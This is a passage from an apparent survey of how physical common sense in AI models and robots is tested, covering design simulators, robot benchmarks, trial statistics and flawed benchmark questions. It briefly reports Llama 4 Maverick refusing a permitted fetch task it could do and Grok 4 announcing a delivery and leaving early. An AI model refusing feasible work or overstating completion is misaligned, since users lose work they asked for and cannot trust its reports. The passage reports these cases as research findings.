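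A simple way to separate understanding from search is to change the requirements once the system has succeeded and allow it only one new attempt. If the stream is 3 m wide and the weight limit is still 10 kg, the winning plank is both too heavy and too weak. The solution is to make it thicker and narrower, for instance 5.5 cm by 12 cm, which brings the stress to 9.9 MPa and the weight to 9.9 kg. A system that had learned why thickness matters should see this quickly, whereas one that had tried sizes at random would have to start over. (Few people would want to cross a stream on a plank 12 cm wide, but the requirements don't mention that either.)

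### Objective marks and what they cost

The best argument for this kind of test is that a simulator can mark open-ended work objectively. There are many good ways to build a bridge, and a simulator can test any of them without a model answer. It also avoids grader fatigue and differences in harshness like those among the chemistry professors in Project Halo. Good writing doesn't raise the score, which removes the main weakness of essay answers. BuildArena's main results rest on 5,184 attempts, far more than a panel of engineers could have examined.

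This reply holds for what the simulator checks, but people still choose the requirements, the minimum load and the number of attempts, and different choices can change how the models rank. Grok-4 did almost three times as well as GPT-5 on the medium rocket task but much worse on the hard one. Someone also needs to look at a sample of the designs that passed, because a program that only measures distance can pass a cart submitted as a catapult.

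Testing takes little effort only after the test has been built. For every EngDesign task, someone had to write a checking program and a reference design, and the task then went through two rounds of review, the second by specialists. Checking a third of the tasks requires specialized software such as MATLAB. The attempts can also take a lot of computation. On the hard bridge task, GPT-5 read an average of 7.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, mostly because it kept rereading the record of what it had built.

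A simulator could also test physical reasoning more directly than these benchmarks do. Before each run, the system could predict which of two changes would strengthen the design more. After a design passes, the system could name a change that would make it fail. In the plank task, the system should predict that extra thickness would help more than extra width, and it might then name a wider stream. The simulator could check both answers by running the changed versions.

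## Guiding robots

The last task on Davis's list is guiding a robot. Carrying out a plan with a real robot can expose mistakes in it, such as choosing a shelf that is too small for a book. But the robot can also fail for reasons unrelated to common sense, such as dropping the book because its grip is weak. To deal with this, some researchers only ask a model what a robot should do, without having a robot do it. Others let a robot act and then try to find out why it failed.

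### Questions with no robot

Many robots now use a large model to decide what to do next and a second system to turn each decision into movements. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests only the large model. It has 6,092 questions with pictures or video, largely from real robots, and covers five abilities: understanding an instruction, perceiving the scene, planning, knowing where to grasp an object or stand to reach it, and explaining a failure.

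About half of the questions are multiple choice or yes/no, so this is a return to the short-answer test. Luo and colleagues argue that a robot's success rate gives little insight into the reasoning behind it. Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) give a similar reason for the question test in *PAC Bench*. When a robot fails, developers want to know whether the model misunderstood the physical situation or whether something went wrong in turning the model into a robot controller. Davis defended his own multiple-choice questions in much the same way in 2015.

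A revised version of RoboBench has scores for 18 models and for people with a background in robotics. The last column of the table gives GPT-5.4's scores when it got the questions without the pictures.

| Ability | People | Best model | GPT-5.4 without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding instructions | 60.5 | 70.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 56.7 |
| Perception | 74.3 | 67.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 27.1 |
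| Planning a whole task | 54.5 | 79.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 73.7 |
| Where to grasp, move or stand | 82.6 | 85.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 25.6 |
| Explaining failures | 64.0 | 53.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 22.3 |

The best models beat the human scores in three of the five rows, even though Luo and colleagues call those scores an upper bound. People with robotics training are unlikely to be so much worse than Claude at planning how to put an apple in a drawer, so the gap more likely comes from how the answers were marked.

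The score for a plan has two halves. The first counts how many actions in a reference plan also appear in the model's plan, with the same skill, object and details. The second counts how many of the important changes, such as the drawer becoming open, the model's plan would bring about. Luo and colleagues multiply each share by 10, round it down, and calculate

score = (action points + change points) / 20.

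Suppose the reference plan is to open a drawer, pick up an apple and put it in the drawer, but a model's plan leaves out the first step. The plan gets 6 points for containing two of the three actions. It gets none for the changes, because the drawer stays shut and the apple can't go in. The score is therefore 6/20, or 30%. Comparing only the two lists of actions would give 67%.

This is a sensible way to mark a missing step by its physical consequences. But the grader is a language model rather than a simulator. It reads the plan and is asked to imagine each step, so it needs the same common sense as the model it is grading. Its marks had a correlation of 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.73 for a simpler method. Luo and colleagues also had four different models grade the same 200 plans. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the graders reached 0.95 for matching actions and 0.85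 for completing the plan. Their agreement about completion was slightly higher (0.90) when the instructions didn't ask them to imagine the steps.

Exact matching may also explain the low human scores, since a person loses marks for dividing a good plan into different steps from the reference plan. Gemini drafted the reference plans and people corrected them, so their wording may suit language models better than it suits people.

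GPT-5.4 planned about as well without the pictures as with them (73.7 against 70.9). On tasks chosen because they depend on the physical attributes of objects, it scored 80 without pictures and 65 with them. A model can evidently write most of the plans without the pictures, but a robot that planned this way might try to open a drawer that was already open. Luo and colleagues cite GPT-5.4's near-chance scores on perception and grasping as evidence that models can't solve RoboBench from general knowledge, but those scores only show this for the perception and grasping questions.

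Some RoboBench instructions only hint at what the person wants, such as "I'm thirsty" instead of a request for a drink. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.9 on explicit instructions and 61.4 on hints, and Luo and colleagues consider this drop a clear weakness. However, people scored about 60 on both, so the model still roughly matched them on hints.

Luo and colleagues also removed every question that all the models got right. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but Davis criticized exam writers for the same habit of leaving out whatever every student knows. A question about putting a watermelon in a sandwich bag, for example, would be dropped once every model could answer it.

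PAC Bench's questions are closer to Davis's. They cover the properties of objects (such as weight and hardness), their affordances (what someone can do with them), and constraints that prevent an action. One question is whether the robot can keep food on a plate, which is upside down in the picture. The constraint questions use 120 simulated pictures as well as photographs taken from a humanoid robot's point of view.

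The results look very poor. Llama 4 Maverick had the best average for properties, at 49.4%. Llama 4 Scout did best at naming at least one correct affordance, at 40.9%. Several models scored close to zero on constraints.

Some of these scores are too low to believe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0% for naming colours in web photographs but 50% in the robot's. Qwen 3 got 0% on all six properties reported for the robot's photographs. The questions are multiple choice with roughly three to five options, so guessing should give at least 20%. The models probably answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept, as GLM-4.5V seems to have done in the appliance tests.

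The affordance questions have a different problem, which is that one annotator chose the accepted answers, up to three common uses for each kind of object. For a chair, these are sitting on it, climbing on it and putting things on it. When Gundawar and colleagues required a model to name every use on the list, almost all scores fell to near zero. A person who said you can sit on a chair, move it and stack it would also fail. The main results include no human scores, which would have shown how much of the difficulty comes from the lists.

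Two other tests show that questions written for robots can have little to do with what a robot needs. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) marks the reasoning as well as the answer. In one of its 1,112 questions, a robot in a supermarket is holding an onion, and the model has to choose between taking an onion from the shelf and putting the one it holds into a bag. The other two options are both "None", so a guess between the real options is right half the time, and it makes sense to mark the reasoning too. But a Qwen model wrote the reference reasoning before people corrected it, and one of the scores measures how closely a response follows that reasoning. This may favour the Qwen models in the comparison.

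*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 410 questions about 200 videos. In one example, the model estimates how fast a person's wrist is moving, looks up the mass of a hand and calculates the hand's kinetic energy. The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 50.4%. The benchmark is meant for robots and other agents in the physical world, but a robot doesn't need to know the energy of a person's hand to pass them a spanner.

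### A building test for real robots

In 2016, Charles Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance, proposed a test that no system could pass just by answering questions. He wanted a "physically embodied" version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. His article appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Clark and Etzioni's defence of exams and Davis's SQUABU questions. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), who introduced the article in *Beyond the Turing Test*, summarized it as an argument for tests that combine language, perception, reasoning and action.

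John Pavlus described the test in more detail in a sidebar to Marcus (2017), *Am I Human?* It has two tracks. In the construction track, the robot gets a pile of parts and has to follow spoken, written and illustrated instructions, as if assembling flat-pack furniture. In the exploration track, it gets toy blocks and a series of open-ended requests: build a wall, build a house, attach a garage to it. At the end of each track, the robot has to explain what it did.

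This test covers most of Davis's list. The robot reads instructions, plans, designs and explains, and the garage is a variant of a situation the robot created a few minutes earlier. Ortiz thought the test almost impossible to game, unless someone put instructions on the internet for everything anyone had ever built. Language models have since learned from an enormous number of instructions, so his argument is less reassuring than it was in 2017, although a robot that knows the instructions still has to stack the blocks.

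Ortiz accepted that the test would be cumbersome and hard to automate. Virtual reality would help, but it would only approximate the real world, where an object might slip or a breeze might disturb it. Pavlus rated the test's difficulty as "science-fictional".

Scoring would also be difficult. Most people would agree on whether a row of blocks is a wall, but they might disagree about whether a larger pile is a house with a garage. If the garage falls down, the cause may be a bad design or the robot's weak grip.

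*BuilderBench* (2025) tests something similar in simulation. A robot learns by playing with blocks without supervision, then has to build structures it has never seen. The set has more than 42 structures, all fixed in advance, so the robot doesn't have to decide what a garage should look like. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) studied language models' physical common sense in a simulated 3D environment, objecting that researchers nearly always tested it with questions about text or pictures.

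### Fetching the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is a more modest test with a real robot, in which a language model has to bring someone butter. The robot is a small wheeled base with a camera and a tray. It has no arms, so people put things on the tray and take them off. Sharrock and colleagues chose it so they could test the decision-making model without needing a second model to control an arm.

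The model chooses one action at a time. It can drive a certain distance, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on a map, send a message, wait, or return to the charging dock. The robot's own software avoids obstacles.

Each of six models attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people also did the tasks through a web interface, using the same tools and without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

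| Task | People | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Say which package contains the butter | 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice that the person has left their desk | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until the person has taken the butter | 67% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
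| Reach the kitchen in moves of up to 4 m | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Do the whole errand within 15 minutes | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| **Average** | **95%** | **37%** | **40%** | **27%** | **30%** | **23%** | **7%** |

The gap between models and people is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the models is not reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. A score of zero on one task is also weak evidence, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all five attempts. The zeros for noticing an absent person are more convincing because all six models failed all five attempts.

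The human figures are also rough. With three people, 67% presumably means that two waited properly and one didn't, but elsewhere the article reports a 50% human success rate on tasks that depend on confirmation. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that their messaging system was awkward even for people.

GPT-5 completed the whole errand twice, although it failed every attempt at two of the tasks that supposedly make it up. The errand is easier than this description suggests, because the robot can travel any distance in one move and the rules for success don't require it to deal with someone who has left their desk. It would therefore be wrong to treat the other five tests as steps of the errand.

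Little of this is physical common sense. Choosing the right package requires knowing that butter has to stay cold, but waiting for someone to take it is mostly a matter of manners. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and drove off to dock six seconds later. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes responded to the request to "pass the butter" by quoting the cartoon *Rick and Morty* instead of doing the task. The line it quoted is a robot's horrified reply on learning that its only purpose is to pass butter.

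All six models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. A language model can also guide a robot by programming it. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write programs that let a robot dog track its own path, detect a beach ball and fetch it. A researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Anthropic ran three trials, timed each stage and judged success informally. The times are useful for comparing programmers, but a program written quickly can still make the dog push the ball away instead of fetching it.

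### Finding the cause of a failure

A robot may fail to bring the butter because it didn't see the right bag (perception), didn't know that butter needs to stay cold (physical judgement), chose a bad sequence of steps (planning) or dropped the butter (grip). A success rate counts all of these as the same failure. Sharrock and colleagues read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked and sorted the failures into five groups: using the tools, spatial reasoning, social understanding, interpreting images and making small movements.

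In one of Claude Opus 4.1's failed attempts to find the butter, the robot started next to three packages: a paper grocery bag, a cardboard box and a box of soda cans. A label on the bag said to chill anything perishable. Claude took a photograph, identified three containers and turned 45° to the right to get a better view of the bag, but this took the packages out of view. It turned 90° to the left to correct this, then another 90° to the left. After taking one more photograph, it wrote that it was lost and would go back to base, without ever giving an answer.

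| Possible cause | Evidence from the attempt |
|---|---|
| Perception | Claude recognized the bag but hadn't read its label |
| Physical judgement | It singled out the right bag, so it probably made the connection with butter |
| Planning | Getting a better view was sensible, but it turned instead of moving closer |
| Keeping track of direction | It ended up facing 135° to the left of where it started |
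| Grip | The robot has no gripper |

The immediate cause of Claude's failure was that it lost track of its direction. After the first left turn, the camera pointed 45° to the left of where it started, so Claude should have turned back to the right. In one successful attempt at the same task, GPT-5 drove forward 20 cm and could then read the label. Sharrock and colleagues count Claude's attempt as a failure under their rules, but point out that a robot that gives up is often better than one that confidently brings the wrong bag.

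Fixing one stage at a time is a firmer test than reading the model's reasoning, which can't settle the matter completely. If Claude gets a close-up photograph of the bag and then gives the right answer, it can read the label and knows what butter needs. If it still fails, the turning wasn't the only problem.

The wheeled robot failed on stairs for two different reasons, which an observer who only saw it fall could not have told apart. In early tests, a model tried to drive it down the stairs. After Sharrock and colleagues told the model that it was controlling a robot with wheels, it began to avoid stairs, so the original problem was missing information about the robot's body. Another time, a model correctly identified some stairs as a hazard and moved the robot closer to take a picture to warn people, but it steered so badly that the robot went over the edge.

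Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake about its body. It refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though it had been told that people would put things on the tray. Sometimes the equipment is at fault. During development, the charging dock stopped working while the battery was running out, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded to repeated orders to dock with pages of increasingly absurd jokes, including a musical about docking.

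Successes need the same scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.1's 60% was the best score for reaching the kitchen in short moves, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed it to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted round the corner and ended up within 4 m of its goal.

In one set of RoboBench questions, people and models were shown recordings of failures by real robot controllers and had to explain them, for instance by deciding whether the gripper was in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. People got 47% right. The best model, a small one trained for robotics, got 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 25%. In another set, people and Gemini both got 81% when they looked for a mistake in a plan, such as a missing step. These mistakes were probably easier to find because the researchers had inserted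 them into correct plans. Still, if trained people can explain fewer than half of the physical failures they watch, tables that sort a robot's failures by cause need to include how often two observers agree.

Luo and colleagues also sorted the errors in plans that the models wrote for RoboBench. Missing steps and wrong actions made up 45%, violations of physical or spatial limits 25%, confusion about objects 24% and formatting errors 6%. Only the violations, which they label common-sense errors, are clearly failures of physical common sense. But the groups overlap, because a model that forgets to open a drawer has both left out a step and ignored that objects can't pass through a closed drawer.

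### Ranking robots by comparison

Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because the kitchens, lighting and objects differ. RoboArena avoids this problem by having an evaluator run two robot controllers on the same task in the same real setting and decide which did better. The evaluator doesn't need an exact definition of success, and different evaluators can use different tasks.

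The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to turn such comparisons into a ranking, and chess ratings use much the same idea. It gives each controller a positive number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

probability that A does better than B = a / (a + b).

Suppose A does better than B in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's strength should be three times B's. If B does better than C in 12 of 18 comparisons, B's strength should be twice C's. Setting C's strength at 1 gives B a strength of 2 and A a strength of 6. The model then predicts that A would do better than C in 6/7 of comparisons, or about 86%, even though nobody has compared A with C. Real results rarely fit together this neatly, so a program searches for the strengths that make all the observed results most likely.

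This is efficient because a new controller doesn't have to be compared with every other one. But small numbers of comparisons can mislead. If two controllers are equally good, a given one has about a 25% chance of winning at least 12 of 20 comparisons.

The model also assumes that a single number, its strength, can describe a controller. Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, B beats C in 15 of 20, and C beats A in 15 of 20. All three get the same strength, although every pair has a clear winner. Something similar could easily happen with robots. In KinDER, the conventional planner did far better with the crowded shelf, while the vision-language-action model did far better with the hook. If most evaluators choose shelf tasks, the planner will rank first.

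A ranking also does not show whether any of the robots is good. If two robots both fail to open a drawer, the one that gets its gripper closer to the handle wins. An evaluator may also prefer a robot that moves smoothly to one that moves jerkily but finds a better solution. To test physical common sense, evaluators would have to record whether each robot succeeded and why they preferred the winner, as well as which robot won.

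### Predicting what a real robot will do

Each real trial needs a robot, a room and someone to reset the objects afterwards, so a simulation or set of questions that could predict the result would be very useful. Sharrock and colleagues used a real robot partly because they think simulations don't reliably predict how messy reality is, although they cite a 1995 paper for this and didn't measure it themselves. A direct check would run the same controllers on the same tasks in a simulator and in a real room. Neither RoboArena, which has only real trials, nor the BEHAVIOR challenge, which has only simulated robots doing household activities, makes this comparison.

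PAC Bench provides weaker evidence, because its questions are about constraints in both simulated pictures and real photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 26% on the simulated pictures and 13% on the real ones. GPT-4.1 Mini got nothing right on the simulated pictures but had the best score on the real ones, about 22%. Qwen 3 had the highest average on the simulated pictures, 31% (the published table gives its overall average as 3.3%, which must be a mistake), but got only about 1% on the real photographs.

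The rank correlation between the two sets of averages for all 17 models is about 0.02, so a model's rank in simulation doesn't predict its rank on the photographs. PAC Bench's simulated scores are therefore not a sound basis for choosing a model for a real robot. The low correlation doesn't prove that simulated pictures are useless, because the two sets contain different scenes and questions, and so many scores are close to zero that the order of the weaker models is largely chance.

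Simulated tests don't always agree with each other either. Luo and colleagues trained eight small vision-language models to control robots and tested them in two simulated environments, CALVIN and LIBERO. In CALVIN, a robot gets five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. In LIBERO, the score is the success rate on ten long tasks at a table. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.4, and it falls to about 0.14 without one model that did unusually well in LIBERO. With a correlation this weak, it is unlikely that both scores predict how well a model would control a robot in the same real kitchen.

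Luo and colleagues ran these tests to find out whether RoboBench's questions predict success in robot control. The table shows the correlations for three groups of questions.

| RoboBench questions about | CALVIN | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and their attributes | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| The scene, including positions and causes | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Where to grasp and how to move | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The researchers conclude that different robot tasks depend on different abilities, with CALVIN relying more on perception and LIBERO more on grasping. This is possible, but eight models are very few to support such a claim, and the correlation of 0.68 could plausibly be due to chance.

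The strong results for CALVIN are also less impressive than they look, because they depend largely on two of the eight models. Those two, from Google's PaliGemma family, did much worse than the others both on questions about objects and in CALVIN. Among the other six, all versions of Qwen, the correlation with CALVIN is about −0.2 for the object questions and roughly zero for the scene questions. The questions can therefore separate the two weak models from the six better ones, but they don't help anyone choose among the six.

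*A Survey of Physical AI* (2026) points out that language can convey that glass is fragile but leaves out most details of position, contact and force. A model may therefore answer every question about a wine glass correctly and still make a robot grip it too hard.

The few comparisons between test scores and performance with real robots give mixed results. AppliancePlan, the model trained to follow manuals, did far better than GPT-5 both on written procedures and on real appliances. But Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest average for object properties in PAC Bench, came last in Butter-Bench, where it had trouble with the robot's controls.

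Training a model for robots doesn't guarantee better results on an errand either. Google DeepMind built Gemini ER 1.5 for reasoning about the physical world, and Sharrock and colleagues considered it the best model of its kind at the time. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts with the butter robot, compared with 12 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. They infer that such training doesn't greatly improve practical skills. The difference is only four attempts, though, and Google hasn't said which version of Gemini it built the model on. Gemini ER 1.5 is about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they didn't test. If Google built it on Flash, the training may have helped a good deal. Three of Gemini ER 1.5's failures at the whole errand came from asking too many questions, although its instructions said to ask only when necessary.

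## Scoring problems that the tasks share

Davis had doubts about scoring long before he proposed the six tasks. In his 2005 funding proposal, he planned to count how many problems about laboratory set-ups his program could solve and how many facts from a chemistry textbook it could express. But he warned that nobody should take these numbers very seriously or treat them as reproducible results. He gave five reasons, and researchers have since found good answers to only some of them.

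### Davis's five reasons

What counts as solving a problem is often vague. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that 98 define success, but no two define it the same way. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation.

Even a time limit can change the result. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), the Toyota Research Institute's robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, where one would expect the task to be easier. The simulator stopped every attempt after a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end the real ones. When the team cut off the real attempts at the simulator's limit, the success rate fell to about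 the same level as in simulation.

The usual advice is to fix the scoring criterion in advance. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the exact conditions of each test and describing the failures as well as counting them. This lets readers check a result, but it doesn't make results from two papers with different criteria comparable.

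Davis's next reason was that pieces of knowledge have no clear boundaries. "Liquid pours out of a tilted test tube" could count as one fact or as several about liquids, containers and gravity. He added that a program may store a fact without being able to use it. Hardly anyone counts a system's facts now, because language models don't keep a list of them. But rubric writers still have to decide whether an explanation of the staked plant contains three points or six. Using the same rubric every time makes the marks more consistent, but that decision is still just as arbitrary.

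The choice of variants was arbitrary too. Programs can now generate thousands of them, but a person still decides what the program may change. Running the same variants more often doesn't solve this. A hundred attempts with each of ten cups would give a good estimate of the success rate for those cups but a poor one for cups in general. Abuelsamen found that 40 of the papers report tests on new objects and that half of these used ten objects or fewer.

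Davis also did not separate the problems he would build the program on from those he would test it on. Most benchmarks now have separate training and test sets, but the two can be almost identical. In LIBERO, the simulated table-top benchmark, the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as the training tasks, and only the starting positions differ slightly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, showed that this can inflate a score. They took three robot controllers with success rates above 90% and changed the tasks. In one task, the controllers had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When a can of alphabet soup was put in the bottle's place, they reached for the can. When the bottle was missing, they grasped at the air, and when the instruction was a string of random letters, they still reached for the bottle.

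When the objects were moved, the success rates of two of the controllers fell to zero on one group of tasks, while the third still succeeded 38% of the time. A newer controller does much better on a different set of changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the original LIBERO and 80.03% on 10,030 altered versions, without extra training. This shows that a controller with a high LIBERO score can have learned more than a fixed sequence of movements. It doesn't show how far controllers have improved, because the two sets of changes may not be equally hard.

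Davis's last reason was that he would be marking his own system. Project Halo had used outside experts, but he couldn't afford them. This is the scoring problem with the best solution today. The Toyota team's evaluators watched the controllers in random order without knowing which was which. Other people then re-marked about 27% of the attempts. They disagreed with the original marks on success in 2.31% of cases and on the detailed rubric questions in 6.25%, so the yes-or-no result was more repeatable.

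### How much ten trials can show

Even with a perfect criterion and an honest marker, a success rate from a few trials is imprecise. Suppose a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts. Its long-run success rate might be 70%, but a robot that succeeds half the time could easily have a lucky day. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's method works well for small numbers. With *n* trials and an observed success rate *p*, the ends of the interval are

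(2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)) / (2(n + z²)),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 successes in 10, this is (17.84 ± 6.86) / 27.68, or about 40% to 89%. For 175 successes in 250, also 70%, the interval is about 64% to 75%. It takes 25 times as many trials to make the interval between four and five times narrower.

Even a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could have a true success rate below 100%. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2%. Comparing two robots takes many more trials, about 356 for each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%.

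Running many trials is rarely a problem on a computer, but trials with real robots take up people's time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of one robot model and its rivals that took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human labour, or about 2.4 minutes per trial. At that rate, the 712 trials for comparing two robots would take about 28 hours for a single task.

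Few laboratories do this. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments in Abuelsamen's survey, 19 never give the number of trials. Among the 39 that state a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 trials. The Toyota team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The tests closest to the everyday physical world therefore tend to have the least precise scores.

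To get more out of each trial, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method that stops testing once the evidence is strong enough and can give credit for partial progress. According to Abuelsamen, a difference that took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures took 18 with graded scores. But someone has to decide how much credit to give for each bit of progress, which brings back the vagueness Davis worried about.

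Robot trials can also be automated. AutoEval uses one trained model to recognize success and another to put the objects back, and it runs about 500 trials a day with roughly three human interventions. It works for simple tasks such as opening a drawer, but it would be harder to automate a test in which a robot builds a house and then adds a garage.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops another approach, which adds simulated trials to a few real ones. Abuelsamen reports that this saves up to a quarter of the real trials if the simulated and real results agree closely, and none if they don't. The results can disagree badly, as when one controller in the AutoEval experiments succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones.

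All these intervals are valid only if the trials are independent, and they apply only to the conditions tested. If a robot succeeds in 175 of 250 attempts in one kitchen, the narrow interval applies only to that kitchen.

### Faulty questions

Davis's 2023 survey of more than 100 common-sense benchmarks found widespread problems with the questions, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* by Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025). They looked closely at HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions in which a model picks the best continuation of a short text. A language model checked every question, and people checked a sample of its work. About 8% of the questions had more than one correct answer, and 85% had wrong options that were absurd even when read alone, such as improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

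When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question and left only the options, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same on average. They also tried this on PIQA, a test of physical common sense in which a model chooses between two ways of reaching an everyday goal. One model scored 86.4% with the goal and 77.1% without it, while guessing would score 50%. Some of the score without the goal could still reflect physical common sense, since a method can be silly whatever its purpose, but a model can't judge whether a method achieves a goal it hasn't been given. The result was similar on a version that people had corrected by hand (84.6% with the goal and 79.7% without it), so better editing alone doesn't solve the problem.

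Faults can lower scores as well as raise them. In three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists who worked with Sous attributed 148 of 152 apparent mistakes to the questions or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as the equivalent √6P/18. But in these benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol seemed to get wrong every time, so they would have missed any mistake in an answer key that the model also made.

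Faulty questions can also hide real mistakes. When a benchmark is nearly solved, researchers may assume that the remaining errors come from bad questions and stop examining those errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still got some elementary-school maths problems wrong.

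Repairing a benchmark seems to matter less for ranking models than for judging how good they are. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models on the original and repaired versions of four common-sense benchmarks. Three of the four repairs left the order of the models largely unchanged, and the repaired versions were no better overall at predicting performance on other tasks. A developer choosing between two models could often use the old version, but someone who wants to know whether a model has physical common sense needs the repaired one.

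### Leaked questions

A question with no errors is still much less useful if a model has already learned the answer. One test for prior exposure hides an answer option and asks the model to supply it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models can supply the hidden option far more often than chance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Some options are easy to guess from the others, but an exact match with an unusual option is good evidence that the model has seen the question.

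Training on similar questions can also raise a model's score, even if it has never seen the test questions themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three maths problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason to solve the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. The same could easily happen with pistons. A model trained on thousands of generated questions about holes and leaks might get Davis's 11 variants right and still fail on questions about a bicycle pump.

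Keeping questions secret prevents direct leaks, but it also stops other researchers from checking them for faults. Both Chizhov's team and Sous found so many errors only by reading the questions. Publishing each set after its scores are final, and writing a new one for the next round, would prevent direct leaks and still let others check the questions, but it would take more work.

### Comparing machines with people

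Leelawat and Griffin list the lack of consistent human baselines as a common weakness of reasoning benchmarks. People often work under different time limits or get a different number of attempts, as in the tests with stories and Angry Birds.

The butter test came closer to a fair comparison, because people controlled the same robot with the same tools. If they had failed too, the robot or its controls would have been the likely cause. A grasping test could include the same check by having a person operate the robot arm through its own cameras.

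Even when a person and a computer take a test under identical conditions, an examiner can assume that the person has common sense but not that the computer does. Davis saw little value in human norms for AI, but a human baseline can help check the questions themselves. If a benchmark's designers claim that any ten-year-old can answer its questions, they should test that claim on ten-year-olds. A low score would suggest that the questions are unclear or harder than the designers thought. A high score is less informative, because people can also reject an absurd option without thinking about the question.

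### One score for several abilities

A success rate can be accurate and still be a poor measure of physical common sense, as in the butter test. The Toyota team's simulations provide another example. One controller turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of 200 attempts, but in 89 of the 200 the robot never moved from its starting position. It succeeded in about 60% of the attempts in which it did move, so the low score was largely due to failures to start.

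Recording which steps a robot completes is a good way to find such problems. The Toyota team asked its evaluators yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A list of completed steps can show where an attempt failed, but it doesn't identify which ability the robot lacked.

Tests designed for separate abilities may not measure different things. If PIQA measured physical common sense in particular, its scores should predict performance on other physical tasks better than scores on a test of social common sense do. Gevers and Daelemans checked this with eight further tasks, including TRIP, the collection of plausible and implausible stories. Common-sense scores predicted TRIP accuracy fairly well, but they found little evidence that physical and social benchmarks measured distinct abilities.

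The study used about 100 examples from TRIP and scored only the chosen answer, not the reasons behind it. It also tested open models from several generations ago. A model that is better at everything tends to score higher on every test, so comparing different models may miss distinctions that would appear if researchers trained one model on a particular skill.

### The six tasks side by side

Outside robotics, researchers rarely publish the cost of a trial, so most of the costs in the table are rough estimates. They exclude the cost of building the test, which can be much higher.

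| Task | What is scored | Who or what marks it | Cost of one trial | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers about a text, or the state of an appliance afterwards | Answer key or simulator | One model response or simulated run | Wrong physical reasons; settings that are easy to guess without the manual |
| Written explanations | Points in a rubric, or an overall judgement | Experts or a model grader | About 5 cents to mark with a model grader; much more with an expert | Good writing without understanding |
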